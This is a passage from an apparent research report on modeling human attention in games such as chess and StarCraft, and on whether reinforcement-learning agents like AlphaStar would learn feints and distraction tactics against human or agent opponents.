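A second approach uses imitation learning on recorded games instead of theory. Chess has the most developed models of this kind because the website Lichess publishes its users' games. Maia, the best-known early example, used the design of the chess program Leela but learned only from human games. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) describes nine versions for different skill levels, trained on a total of 100 million games. Maia predicted a person's exact move up to 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish, another leading program. When someone made a terrible blunder, Maia predicted that exact blunder more than 25% of the time.

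A later model called Allie also predicts how long people think. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million games by minimising the following sum over every move:

−log *p*(*m*) + (*t̂* − *t*)² + (*v̂* − *v*)²

The first term penalises the network for giving a low probability *p* to the move *m* that the person chose. The other two penalise errors in the predicted thinking time *t̂* and the predicted result *v̂*. The correlation between Allie's thinking times and those of real players was 0.697, where 1 is perfect. Allie also resigned in 86% of the positions where a human did, and it almost never resigned where a human played on.

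For StarCraft, the same method could predict the next command, the next camera movement and the delay before each. Allie tends to predict shorter thinking times than people need, probably because most moves in fast chess take under five seconds, so short guesses are usually close. That error would matter a great deal in StarCraft, because an attacker is most interested in the rare occasions when someone takes much longer than usual.

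Accuracy at predicting human chess moves has improved slowly. On a shared test set of 884,049 positions, Maia scores 51.6%, its successor Maia-2 52.0% and Allie 55.7%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% for Maia-3. A score of 100% is unrealistic because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, the same person may choose different moves in the same position. If a player chooses one move 60% of the time and another 40%, even a perfect model can match only 60% of their choices in that position.

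For the same reason, accuracy is an incomplete test. A model that gives those two moves probabilities of 99% and 1% is also right 60% of the time, but it badly misrepresents the player. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) similarly criticises move accuracy for failing to capture the natural variability of human decisions. The −log *p* term in Allie's objective distinguishes the two models because it heavily penalises the overconfident one whenever the player chooses the second move.

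These models mostly describe groups of people. Anderson and colleagues compare playing against Maia to playing against a committee, because individual players' odd mistakes average out. To exploit one person, an agent would need a model of that person. According to *Matilda* (2026), retraining Maia on a single player improves accuracy by four or five percentage points but requires at least 5,000 of their games, and retraining on about 1,000 often makes predictions worse. The more recent Maia4All starts from similar players it has already modeled and needs only about 20 games. A series of StarCraft matches could realistically provide that many, although a StarCraft player has many more possible commands than a chess player has moves.

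Imitation can also miss a common human weakness, such as chess players' tendency to overlook backward moves. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports a test in which Maia and Leela took turns at random as a team against Stockfish, which led to positions unlike those in ordinary human games. Maia showed most of the human biases that the researchers looked for, but it was no less likely than Leela to move backwards. An agent that practised against Maia in such positions would not learn that people tend to overlook backward moves.

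### Assuming people do their best within limits

*Computational rationality* is the assumption that people act as well as their limits allow. The modeller specifies a goal and the limits, such as a narrow field of vision or a slow hand. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that maximises the expected discounted reward within those limits, E[Σ γ^t *r*_t], where *r*_t is the reward at time *t* and γ is the discount factor. The model may learn to glance at the minimap every few seconds because doing so increases its expected reward, without the modeller programming that behaviour.

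The modeller still has to set the limits. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) takes some from earlier experiments, for example on how long eye movements last, and infers others from users' behaviour. Approximate Bayesian computation simulates behaviour with many different parameter values and keeps those that produce results close to the human data.

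Jokinen and colleagues' driving model comes closest to the problem a StarCraft defender faces. It contains one agent that drives, one that searches a touchscreen, and a supervisor that decides which of them gets to use the eyes. The supervisor's only information is each agent's expected future reward. While the eyes are on the touchscreen, the driving agent's uncertainty grows, and so do its expected penalties for leaving the road. When these outweigh the benefit of finishing the search, the supervisor returns the eyes to the road. Each switch takes 0.2 seconds, during which the car continues unwatched.

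The model's glances, like those of human drivers, are shorter at higher speeds and longer when lane assistance helps to steer. In a laboratory data set with eight conditions, it accounted for 89% of the variation in average glance duration but only 53% of the variation in how far cars drifted sideways. A StarCraft version could replace the road with a battle and the touchscreen with the home base, although an opponent, unlike a road, can try to exploit the player's inattention.

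Yoon and colleagues built a model of this type for first-person shooters, games in which players aim and shoot from their character's point of view. It has eight adjustable parameters for each player, including the amount of noise in vision and in hand movements. When fitted to 20 players, half of them professionals, it reproduced the time they took to aim and shoot with an average error of 43.5 milliseconds and their success rate with an average error of 10.8 percentage points. The fitted values suggest that professionals have less noise and different motivation.

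Because the limits are explicit, a modeller can change one, for example by shrinking the camera view, and see what the model predicts. This is hard to do with a network that has only imitated past games. The model's weakness is that it assumes people have found the best policy. A beginner may lose workers because they have never learned to check the base, and the model would wrongly attribute the loss to slow eyes or hands. The two kinds of loss require different attacks, because a beginner can learn to check the base after one bad experience but cannot quickly acquire faster hands.

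### What replays and eye trackers record

All three approaches depend on data about attention, which nobody can record directly. In StarCraft replays, the delay between a camera move and the player's next action is a close counterpart to a laboratory reaction time. Thompson, McColeman and colleagues examined 996,163 action sequences in *Using video game telemetry data to research motor chunking* and found that the first action after a camera move is slower than those that follow. This fits the idea that players need a moment to take in the new view, but it does not show what they looked at.

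Some commands also require hardly any thought, like Komincz's flicking between groups of units without giving them orders. Huang (2017) found that top players habitually do something similar at the start of matches. A model that treated every command as a sign of attention would wrongly classify these players as extremely busy. It is just as easy to underestimate what a player is attending to, because a skilled player can order new soldiers from a building without moving the camera to it.

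Eye tracking also records where a player looks within a single camera view, including glances at the minimap. *Difference in gaze control ability between low and high skill players* (Jeong, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2022) found that StarCraft experts moved their eyes faster and more often than weak players and scanned a wider part of the screen. Two players with identical camera movements could therefore differ greatly in how soon they notice a transport.

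But people can attend to something without looking at it, which psychologists call *covert attention*. A player may watch a battle while following a red dot at the edge of their vision or remembering that an attack is due. Eye trackers can't measure this. An attack may not surprise a player even if they haven't looked at the place where it happens.

#### Gaze data from Atari games

Much of the research on gaze in video games uses Atari-HEAD, a collection of more than 117 hours of play in 20 Atari games with eye-tracking data. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, trained a network on data from six of the games to predict where people look. The network scored 0.968 on a common scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also found that players rarely look at their own character, so one cannot assume that their eyes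 follow it.

Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, try to better capture covert attention. They train one network to hide most of the screen and another to predict the player's next action from what remains. The visible regions help predict the decision, whether or not the player looked at them. In the racing game Enduro, they include the player's own car, although people mostly look at the road ahead. With 16% of the picture visible in both cases, predictions from the network's regions were about four percentage points more accurate than predictions from regions chosen by gaze.

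Krauss and Yairi do not take this as proof of covert attention. Their network learned to find whatever helps predict actions, so it may use details the player never noticed. The regions it selected matched human gaze only slightly better than a patch in the middle of the screen, and the difference was not statistically significant.

*CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data to test a computationally rational model. The model sees one of 25 sections of the screen at a time, remembers the last four, and chooses both where to look and what to do. Its scores in two of three games were close to those of non-expert humans. Averaged over the early part of a game, it looked at roughly the same places as people did, but in a quite different order, and it regularly missed approaching enemies that people would have checked. An attacker mainly needs the order, because knowing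 that a player spends a tenth of the game looking at their base is of little use without knowing when.

### Testing the model on new people and under pressure

A model of human players should be able to predict people it wasn't trained on, but many tests don't require this. Krauss and Yairi pooled data from four players and set aside a random fifth of the moments for testing, so frames from the same few seconds of play could end up in both the training and test sets. They acknowledge that their accuracy figures may be too optimistic for a new player. Yoon and colleagues also report errors for players to whom they had fitted the model. A stricter test would leave out every game by some players, predict those players' behavior, and report the errors for each person, because a good average can hide a few people whom the model gets completely wrong.

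Time pressure is harder to test because the data contain little of it. Zhang and colleagues excluded all moves made after a player's clock fell below 30 seconds from their accuracy test, and Monroe and colleagues removed such moves from their training data as well. This makes sense for a study of chess skill, because hurried moves are noisy, but a model of distraction needs to predict those moves. Atari-HEAD also lacks time pressure. Its players could pause, and the games ran at no more than 20 frames a second instead of the usual 60, because eye movements were rushed and inaccurate at full speed. In Asterix, these players scored 135,000 points, while non-experts in an ordinary setting scored 620.

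The most convincing test of a model is to predict a situation that the modeller did not use for fitting. Jokinen and colleagues set their parameters with data from a driving simulator, then used the same parameters to predict glances by drivers of more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. The model accounted for 97% of the variation between average glance lengths for three speed ranges, with and without lane assistance. This is strong evidence that it captures how drivers adapt, but weaker evidence that it predicts single glances. The predicted glances were also somewhat too long with assistance and too short without it.

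Experimenters could test the StarCraft model in a similar way. They would measure losses to single and double attacks, fit the response time and the extra wait, and predict the loss to a triple attack. With the numbers above, the prediction is 82.5. If players became flustered and took three more seconds to get to the third front instead of two, they would lose 92.5. If they gave up one base to save the others, the loss could be far larger, and the simple queue model would be wrong.

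### Exploiting the model instead of the person

Errors that hardly affect a model's average accuracy can become serious once an agent trains against the model. The agent searches for whatever works best, including tactics that work only because the model is wrong. If 100 tactics gain nothing against people, but the model's estimate of each gain is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 damage, the best-looking tactic will appear to gain about 12.5 damage. This overestimate grows as the agent tries more tactics.

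Systematic errors are worse, because the agent can seek them out. In the worked example, six simultaneous attacks do 345 damage to a human defender and only 45 to a parallel one. An agent trained on this model would learn to split its army into as many small groups as possible. A real player might counter this by sending the main army straight to the attacker's undefended base, which the model doesn't allow for. Similarly, if alarms always attract the simulated player's gaze, the agent will set off alarms continually, even though the basketball experiments suggest that people soon stop falling for tricks they see too often.

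In chess, the version of Allie that only imitates people chose the human move 55.7% of the time, but played at a rating of about 2136 against opponents rated 2500. It gave away pieces in ways that strong players do not. Zhang and colleagues then let it look ahead, for longer in positions where a human would think longer. Its rating against the same class of opponents rose to 2528, but its accuracy rose only to 55.9%. An agent trained against the first version could have won many games by waiting for blunders that real experts would not make, and the model's weakness would have been almost invisible in the accuracy figures.

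Testing the trained agent in simulation doesn't show how it would perform against real people if the simulated person follows the same model used in training. In Wu and colleagues' main example, a program assigns police patrols to deter simulated criminals whose choices follow prospect theory by design, so the results cannot show how well the patrols would work against people who don't follow it.

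A partial remedy is to train the agent against many human models with different but plausible parameters and to prefer tactics that work against all of them. If players could take anywhere from one to three extra seconds to respond to a second front, their limited attention still adds 10 to 30 damage to a double attack, so the agent can rely on that tactic without knowing the exact delay. Constant alarms work only against models in which players never get used to them. Training against many models does not protect against a mistake they all share, such as a rule that players always defend every base. To find such mistakes, developers have to let the agent play real people and compare its results with the models' predictions.

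## When would training reward an agent for attacking attention?

Reinforcement learning makes an agent use a tactic more often when that tactic wins more games against the opponents in training than the alternatives do. If none of those opponents can be distracted, distraction wins no extra games, so training doesn't reward it, however well it would work against people.

Agents can overfit to the opponents they train against. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent that had practised against only one fixed opponent beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, but lost by an average of 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent of the same design that had also practised against itself.

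### The incentive as a formula

Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population, describes this process with the replicator equation. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare it with the learning rules of modern agents:

rate of change of π(*a*) = π(*a*) × [*u*(*a*) − *ū*]

Here π(*a*) is the share of games in which the agent uses tactic *a*, *u*(*a*) is its average result with that tactic, and *ū* is its average result overall. When the agent plays a mixture of opponents,

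*u*(*a*) = Σ_o *q*(*o*) × *W*(*a*, *o*)

where *q*(*o*) is the share of training games against opponent *o* and *W*(*a*, *o*) is the win rate of the tactic against that opponent. In pure self-play, *q* is zero for every human being, so it makes no difference how well the tactic works on people.

Attention needs a term of its own. Suppose an agent can attack on two fronts or on one. Against a fully attentive opponent, the two-front attack changes its win rate by *m*, and against a distractible opponent by *m* + *d*. If a share *p* of its training opponents are distractible, the average gain is

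Δ = *m* + *p* × *d*

The term *m* covers effects unrelated to distraction, such as the benefit of controlling both groups precisely or the disadvantage of splitting an army. The term *d* is the extra gain from the opponent's limited attention. Training favours the two-front attack when Δ is positive. If *m* is −4 percentage points and *d* is 20, that requires more than a fifth of the training opponents to be distractible. If none are, the agent will drop the tactic, even though it would have raised the agent's win rate against distractible people by 16 points. If *m* is positive, the agent will learn to attack on two fronts anyway, but for reasons unrelated to attention.

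The use of a tactic also grows slowly if the agent rarely tries it. Most current agents learn by some form of policy gradient, and Hennes and colleagues show that its update has an additional factor of π(*a*), the probability of choosing action *a*, compared with the replicator equation. Suppose an agent chooses between two tactics, using one with probability π, and that tactic yields Δ more reward on average than the other. Its use grows at a rate of π(1 − π)Δ under the replicator equation and 2π²(1 − π)²Δ under the basic policy gradient. If the agent uses the tactic in 1% of games instead of half, growth is about 25 times slower under the replicator equation and about 640 times slower under the policy gradient.

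Hennes and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the time tails becomes the right move, the policy-gradient learner has almost stopped playing it and is slow to switch. An agent that stopped using distraction early in training could be similarly slow to resume it if developers later introduced human-like opponents.

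### A battle on two fronts

A simple model of combat can show where *m* and *d* come from. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, writes it as two equations for *R* red units and *G* green units:

d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

The effectiveness *r* or *g* is the rate at which one unit destroys enemies. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant during the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, and the difference in strength determines how many of the winners survive.

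Suppose ten attackers meet ten equally effective defenders on each of two fronts. If both players direct both fights, the difference on each front is 10² − 10² = 0, and nobody survives. If the defender can direct only one fight, and undirected units are half as effective, the difference on the other front is 10² − 0.5 × 10² = 50, so √50, or about seven, attackers survive there.

This gain disappears if the attacker's attention is just as limited. If both players watch the same front, the units on the other front are equally ineffective and wipe each other out. If they watch different fronts, about seven attackers survive on one and about seven defenders on the other.

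Splitting the army is also risky. If the 20 defenders can meet each group in turn, about √(20² − 10²) = √300 ≈ 17 of them survive the first fight and √(300 − 10²) = √200 ≈ 14 survive the second. MacKay points out that two identical battles fought at the same time end exactly as one large battle would, so the attacker loses nothing by splitting if the defender splits too.

If we use survivors as a proxy for win rate, we can put these numbers into the formula for Δ. An attacker gains seven survivors against distractible defenders and loses 14 against attentive defenders who bring their army together, so the attacker breaks even when two-thirds of opponents are distractible. If the attentive defenders split their army instead, any share of distractible opponents is enough for a net gain.

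Half effectiveness is a large penalty for inattention. In the earlier example of ten marines, directing their fire left about four survivors, which by the same law means that undirected units were 84% as effective as directed ones. The required share of distractible opponents then rises to 78%. Splitting an army carries no penalty in hand-to-hand fighting, where only one unit can attack another at a time, because strength grows in proportion to numbers instead of their square. Twenty defenders who fight two groups of ten in turn would have nobody left.

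*Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) uses a version of the square law to predict the outcomes of StarCraft battles. MacKay reports that the law fits historical battles poorly, because real fighting is rarely one continuous mêlée. The law is therefore more useful for explaining why an incentive exists than for predicting its size.

### What AlphaStar took from human games

The simplest way for an agent to learn attention attacks is to copy them. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe how the final version of AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% by rating. The developers then refined the network on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. These players had all faced human opponents, so their raids were already adapted to the limits of human attention, and the network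 could copy them without any reward for distraction.

Using only won games adds a small incentive for tactics that beat people. Suppose that 30% of strong players' games include a two-front raid, and that players win 60% of those games but 50% of games overall. Raids then appear in 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 36% of the won games. This selection is in effect one step of the replicator equation with people as the opponents. It is probably the only step in AlphaStar's training where success against people made a tactic more common.

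The reinforcement learning that followed used only games between agents, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The developers also penalised each agent whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In a simplified version of this penalty, the agent maximises its average result minus λ times its divergence from human play. Its odds of using a tactic are then the human odds multiplied by *e*^(Δ/λ), where Δ is how much the tactic improves its average result.

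Suppose people raid on two fronts in 20% of games. If these raids make no difference against other agents, the penalty for departing from human play keeps the agent raiding in 20% of games too. If the raids lower its average result by 0.05 and λ is 0.1, the share falls only to 13%, whereas without the penalty it would fall towards zero. AlphaStar could therefore have kept human raids that gained nothing in training, so its two-front raids don't show that it learned to distract anyone.

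Some agents also received extra rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game. Each strategy description listed the first 20 buildings and units made, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. These rewards could encourage an agent to build transports, but the descriptions didn't specify where or when to use them.

AlphaStar's strength depended heavily on human data. In smaller experiments, agents trained without it reached an internal rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent. The rating rose to 1,020 when agents started from the imitation network, to 1,400 when the penalty was added, and to 1,540 when the strategy rewards were added as well.

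### Self-play between agents with limited attention

Self-play can reward attention attacks if the agents have limited attention themselves. AlphaStar's agents had somewhat limited attention, because they had to move a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, including camera moves. If a raid takes three actions to launch and six to repel, the attacker has 19 left for the main battle and the defender has 16. The incentive depends on this difference, since an attacker who is equally stretched gains nothing. Attackers have some advantages because they choose the moment and can give some orders in advance.

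AlphaStar's limits differed from a person's, though. Each agent's input included the position, but not the type, of any enemy unit outside the camera view that its own units could see. A transport that a person might overlook on the minimap therefore appeared in the agent's input at once. The agents did have lapses, because each chose in advance when to observe the game next. The wait averaged 370 milliseconds but could last several seconds, during which the agent could not respond to anything. A well-timed raid could exploit that gap, but an agent trained against AlphaStar would learn the timing of AlphaStar's lapses rather than a person's.

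There is some evidence that AlphaStar itself was distractible. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, said that once AlphaStar had a limited camera, it did not always catch everything when he multitasked. This is one player's impression, but it suggests that *p* × *d* was above zero in AlphaStar's training.

McDonald and Tsang tested directly how a limit on agents changes what they learn. In their simplified fighting game, they varied the delay between choosing an action and carrying it out. With no delay, agents trained through self-play learned only to react. With more delay, they had to predict more of their opponent's moves, and with a very long delay, they played almost at random. Agents with a delay of 12 frames, or a fifth of a second, won nearly every game against an opponent that never moved, while agents without a delay could not cope with it at all.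 A feint is probably worth learning only at intermediate delays, because an opponent with perfect reactions can wait until the real move begins, and one that plays at random doesn't respond to anything.

Fast agents may also have little need for deception. *At Human Speed* (2018) recounts that self-play agents with no reaction delay had already beaten professionals at the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. Vinyals and colleagues found that raising AlphaStar's action limit made it weaker, possibly because agents spent more of their training refining unit control and less learning varied strategies. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026) proposes giving agents a fixed number of decisions per second or per game, so that they have to learn how to distribute them. In self-play, this limit would also give each agent a reason to make its opponent waste decisions.

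### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

AlphaStar's agents trained in a "league", where they faced other agents as well as copies of themselves. The league began with three main agents, one for each of the game's races, and nine exploiters. Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters trained to find weaknesses across the league. Frozen copies of all these agents regularly joined the league as further opponents, bringing the total to almost 900 players in 44 days.

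A main agent spent 35% of its games on self-play and 50% on past members of the league. The remaining 15% went to exploiters and to older main agents that it could no longer beat. For games against past members, agent *A* met opponent *B* with probability

*f*(P[*A* beats *B*]) / Σ_C *f*(P[*A* beats *C*]), where *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*k*

The sum covers every candidate opponent *C*, and a larger *k* concentrates play on the hardest ones. Suppose *k* is 2 and a main agent beats 99 of its 100 opponents 90% of the time. The last opponent is an exploiter that beats the main agent in 70% of games by raiding on several fronts. The exploiter's weight is 0.7² = 0.49, and the others together have 99 × 0.1² = 0.99. The main agent therefore meets the exploiter in 33% of these games instead of 1%, until it learns to defend itself.

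An exploiter can discover an attention attack, but the league then trains the main agents to resist it, and the tactic stops working. The formula also matches agents less often with opponents they have learned to exploit. If a main agent beats a distractible opponent 95% of the time and an attentive one 50% of the time, their weights are 0.0025 and 0.25, so it meets the distractible one in only 1% of games. This lowers *p* in the formula for Δ from 0.5 to 0.01. The method is therefore sensible for training an agent that no opponent can exploit, but poor for training one to exploit weak opponents fully.

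Specialised tactics therefore remained mostly with the exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about three million that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents, the ones that played against people.

Exploiters also take a lot of computing power to train. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that with less computing power, a league like AlphaStar's produced exploiters that could hardly keep up with the main agent. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that in a reimplementation of AlphaStar, exploiters lost their ability to find weaknesses later in training. In the paper's own system, ROA-Star, many exploiters had to follow either a strategy that was working well or one that the main agent had hardly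 explored. After ten days, ROA-Star's main agent won at least 44% of its games against every player from either league, while the reimplemented AlphaStar's lowest win rate was 1%. A developer could similarly tell exploiters to attack in two places at once, but they would still learn which attacks distract agents.

### Practice against people and models of people

Self-play agents can beat people without training against them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the structure of competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help an agent that expected perfect play. In the paper's example, an agent chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points and gets 7 because the human replies badly. The agent benefits from the mistake but did nothing to cause it. It would still avoid a move worth 2 points against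 perfect play and 20 after a common human mistake.

Carroll and colleagues trained agents for cooperation, where a partner's unexpected mistakes do harm. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, and trained a network on them to imitate human players. They then trained an agent to play alongside this human model. Training worked best when it began with self-play and gradually switched to the human model. The resulting agent did much better than self-play agents when paired with a separate model of human players. It also did better with real people in most kitchens, but by a smaller margin.

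Developers could use the same method with the human model as an opponent. This is the most direct way to reward an agent for distracting its opponent, because every training opponent is then distractible and *p* is 1, but *d* is only as accurate as the model. A model that imitates people faithfully may also fail in unfamiliar situations. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) addresses this weakness by adding reinforcement learning while keeping the model close to human play. That could make the model less useful for studying distraction, because reinforcement learning may remove the lapses that an attacker would exploit.

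For ROA-Star, Huang and colleagues used 120,938 human games to train a network that predicts an opponent's hidden units, buildings and technology. Their agents received a reward every 30 seconds if scouting had made the predictions more accurate. In an experiment with the reimplemented AlphaStar, these additions raised the win rate against one strategy from 22% to 52%. The network did not predict where an opponent was looking, but a developer could train a similar one to do so using recorded camera movements.

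#### Learning from live games

An agent could also learn directly from games against people, which would remove the need for a model of human players, but getting enough games would be difficult. Huang and colleagues had three professionals play 20 games each against ROA-Star, at about ten minutes a game. One earned a flat 100 yuan per game, and the other two earned 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss.

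Suppose a feint raises an agent's win rate from 50% to 55%. An 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance requires about 1,600 games with the feint and 1,600 without. At the flat rate, these games would cost 320,000 yuan and take more than 500 hours to play. By comparison, each AlphaStar main agent learned from roughly 60 million ten-minute games, judging by its reported processing speed and average time between observations.

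A game company could collect far more games from its ordinary customers, and an agent could learn faster from the damage each raid does than from wins alone. But people change while the agent is learning. ROA-Star started with an advantage over all three professionals, and its win rate fell as they learned more about it and tried other strategies. If players adapt to a feint in the same way, *d* shrinks while the agent is still measuring it.

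### Decoys and late rewards

An agent may never learn to distract its opponent, even when doing so would raise its win rate. A decoy is useful only if a second strike follows at the right moment. Suppose a decoy alone lowers the win rate by 2 percentage points, while a decoy with a well-timed strike raises it by 10. Decoys then raise the win rate on average only if the well-timed strike follows more than one time in six. If an untrained agent manages this one time in a hundred, decoys lower its win rate by almost 1.9 points, and training will remove them before the agent has learned the strike.

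McDonald and Tsang's fighting game contains an example of this problem. One powerful attack requires the player to hold the attack button for 15 consecutive steps and then release it while pressing a direction. An agent that presses buttons at random completes this sequence about 0.001% of the time, and even a correctly performed attack may fail, depending on what the opponent does. Over 25 million steps of training, agents hardly ever used the attack. One version learned it briefly and then lost it. Agents used it much more when the researchers added single actions that start and release the charge. A ready-made "decoy, then strike" action might help in the same way, though the developer would then have invented part of the tactic.

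The reward also comes late. McDonald and Tsang discount rewards by a factor of 0.995 for each step of delay. At that rate, a win 1,000 steps after a decoy counts for less than 1% of its value. AlphaStar's developers did not discount the result, but every action in a game then shared the credit or blame for a single win or loss.

They reduced this problem in two ways. First, they used a learning rule that credits an action for good play that follows it but does not penalise it for a later blunder. If an agent makes a promising decoy and then bungles the strike, the rule rates the decoy by how good the position was before the mistake. Second, they gave the opponent's observations during training to the network that estimated the chance of winning. In tests against a fixed set of opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents trained without the opponent's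 information. If this information included the opponent's camera position, the network could have immediately assigned a higher value to a raid while the opponent was looking elsewhere.

Developers could shorten the delay further by rewarding an agent whenever its opponent looks away from an attack. But then the agent would learn to draw the opponent's gaze whether or not this helped it win, and its success would not show that ordinary training rewards distraction.

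### Would more training or a general model be enough?

Larger training runs can overcome some of these obstacles, because they try rare combinations more often and measure small gains more accurately. The league also improved on simpler methods, and *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that training against a more varied pool of opponents gave better results than plain self-play. But if *p* is zero, *p* × *d* stays zero however long training lasts. More self-play may even make an agent less likely to exploit people, because it brings the agent closer to an equilibrium strategy.

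General-purpose AI models might not need a training reward to discover this tactic. They have learned from large amounts of human writing, including advice on raids and feints, so they could plan a distraction before playing any games. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked AI coding agents to write programs that play StarCraft II. Each agent received a description of the game and an interface, but no example program. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs to play against the strongest built-in opponent, which receives unfair advantages. Each program played 16 test games, and they won 16, 5 and 12 of them, respectively.

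Coding agents can also investigate why a game went badly instead of inferring the reason from many wins and losses. In one case, an agent noticed that its program had taken almost the entire time limit to win. It replayed the scenario with more measurements and found that the army was wandering because it had no record of where the enemy's buildings were. After the agent added a systematic search, the program won in 67% less time. An agent that could examine recordings of human opponents in this way might learn much more from 20 games than reinforcement learning does.

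Huang and Xiao tested the coding agents' programs only against scripted opponents, however, so they could not test whether a raid would distract a person. Their results fit the same pattern as the air hockey results. GPT-6 Astra's best program for the strongest opponent won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels, but the programs it wrote for the weaker "Elite" opponent won at most one game in six against the strongest one.

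Other language-model agents play StarCraft directly, usually through a text interface that leaves out control of individual units. Such an agent could decide to send a transport, but would have little control over what happens in the seconds when a defender is looking elsewhere. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) notes that earlier language-model StarCraft agents did not learn from their own games in any structured way.

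## Have learning agents discovered feints and decoys?

An agent may have a reason to learn feints even if its training opponents never lose concentration. A feint can work against any opponent that must respond before knowing whether an attack is real, and any agent with a reaction delay must do this. Self-play could therefore produce feints without human opponents or human data.

### A game in which feints pay

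Suppose that in each round, the attacker either attacks for real or feints, starting one attack and following it with another. The defender either commits at once to blocking the first move or waits to see more. The attacker's chances of landing a hit are as follows:

| | Defender commits | Defender waits |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Feint | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If the attacker never feinted, the defender would always commit, and only 20% of attacks would succeed. If the attacker always feinted, the defender would always wait, and 30% would succeed. The attacker does better by mixing the two. If it feints with probability *f*, its success rate is 0.2 + 0.6*f* when the defender commits and 0.7 − 0.4*f* when the defender waits. A flawless defender chooses the response with the lower rate, so the attacker does best when the two rates are equal, which happens at *f* = 0.5, where 50%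 of attacks succeed.

The defender has to mix as well. If it commits with probability *c*, a real attack succeeds with probability 0.7 − 0.5*c* and a feint with probability 0.3 + 0.5*c*. The two probabilities are equal, at 0.5, when *c* = 0.4. In equilibrium, the attacker feints half the time, the defender commits 40% of the time, and half of all attacks succeed.

This defender knows all the numbers and never overlooks anything, but the possibility of a feint still raises the attacker's success rate from 20% to 50%, because the defender recognises the move too late. If it could recognise the move in time in a share *q* of rounds, it would commit against real attacks and wait against feints in those rounds. The attacker's success rate would then be 0.5 − 0.25*q*, falling to 0.3 at *q* = 0.8 and staying there for higher *q*. This agrees with the earlier point that feints gain little against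 agents with very short reaction delays.

*Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) analyses a richer version in which the attacker divides its resources between the attack and misdirection, and the defender gets an imperfect signal of the plan. If the signal reveals little, the attacker always puts more into the attack than into misdirection. If it reveals a lot, the attacker feints only some of the time, but when it does, it puts more than half of its resources into misdirection. A StarCraft player facing an opponent who scouts well might likewise need to commit most of the army to a feint to make it convincing.

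### When the opponent learns

People may not play the equilibrium. If a human commits 70% of the time, a feint succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 and a real attack with probability 0.35, so an agent exploiting this person would feint every time. Once the human learns to wait, constant feinting succeeds with probability 0.3, while the equilibrium mixture would still succeed with probability 0.5. Over 20 rounds, constant feinting has more expected successes than the equilibrium mixture only if the human takes at least 12 rounds to adapt.

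The agent also has to find out that the person commits too often. Distinguishing someone who commits 70% of the time from someone who commits 40% takes about 20 rounds by the usual statistical standards, and the person's behavior may have changed by then.

An attacker could instead change its tactics along with the defender. Some of the opponents that Ahmadi and colleagues study choose whatever would have worked best against the attacker's past moves. In this game, such a defender waits if more than half of those moves were feints, and we assume it commits otherwise. The attacker can then alternate between feints and real attacks. The feint succeeds 80% of the time because the defender commits. Feints then make up more than half of the past moves, so the defender waits in the next round and a real attack succeeds 70% of the time. The average is 0.75, which is 0.25 more than any fixed mixture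 achieves in the long run.

A person would soon notice strict alternation. Even against an opponent who only counts, planning a deception can be hard in larger games. Ahmadi and colleagues give exact methods for cases with few actions or an opponent with a short memory. But they prove that, in general, even getting close to the best plan against this kind of opponent is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently.

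### Boxing agents with ready-made feints

Liu and Peng made the most detailed attempt so far to build feints into learning agents. Their paper, *Feint Behaviors and Strategies* (2024), divides a punch into three parts, in which the arm stretches out, hits the opponent and retracts. Since the retraction looks roughly like the stretch played backwards, there are three ways to cut a feint from a punch:

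- Start the punch, stop partway and reverse the movement.
- Take the last part of the retraction and join it to its own reversal.
- Find two similar poses, one before the hit and one after it, and leave out everything in between.

The program chooses a real attack first, then searches for a feint that ends in a pose from which that attack can begin. In one illustration, a fake punch to the head makes the opponent raise its guard, and a hook to the waist follows. If the feint is too short, the opponent is still defending when the real attack arrives, and if it is too long, the opponent has time to hit first.

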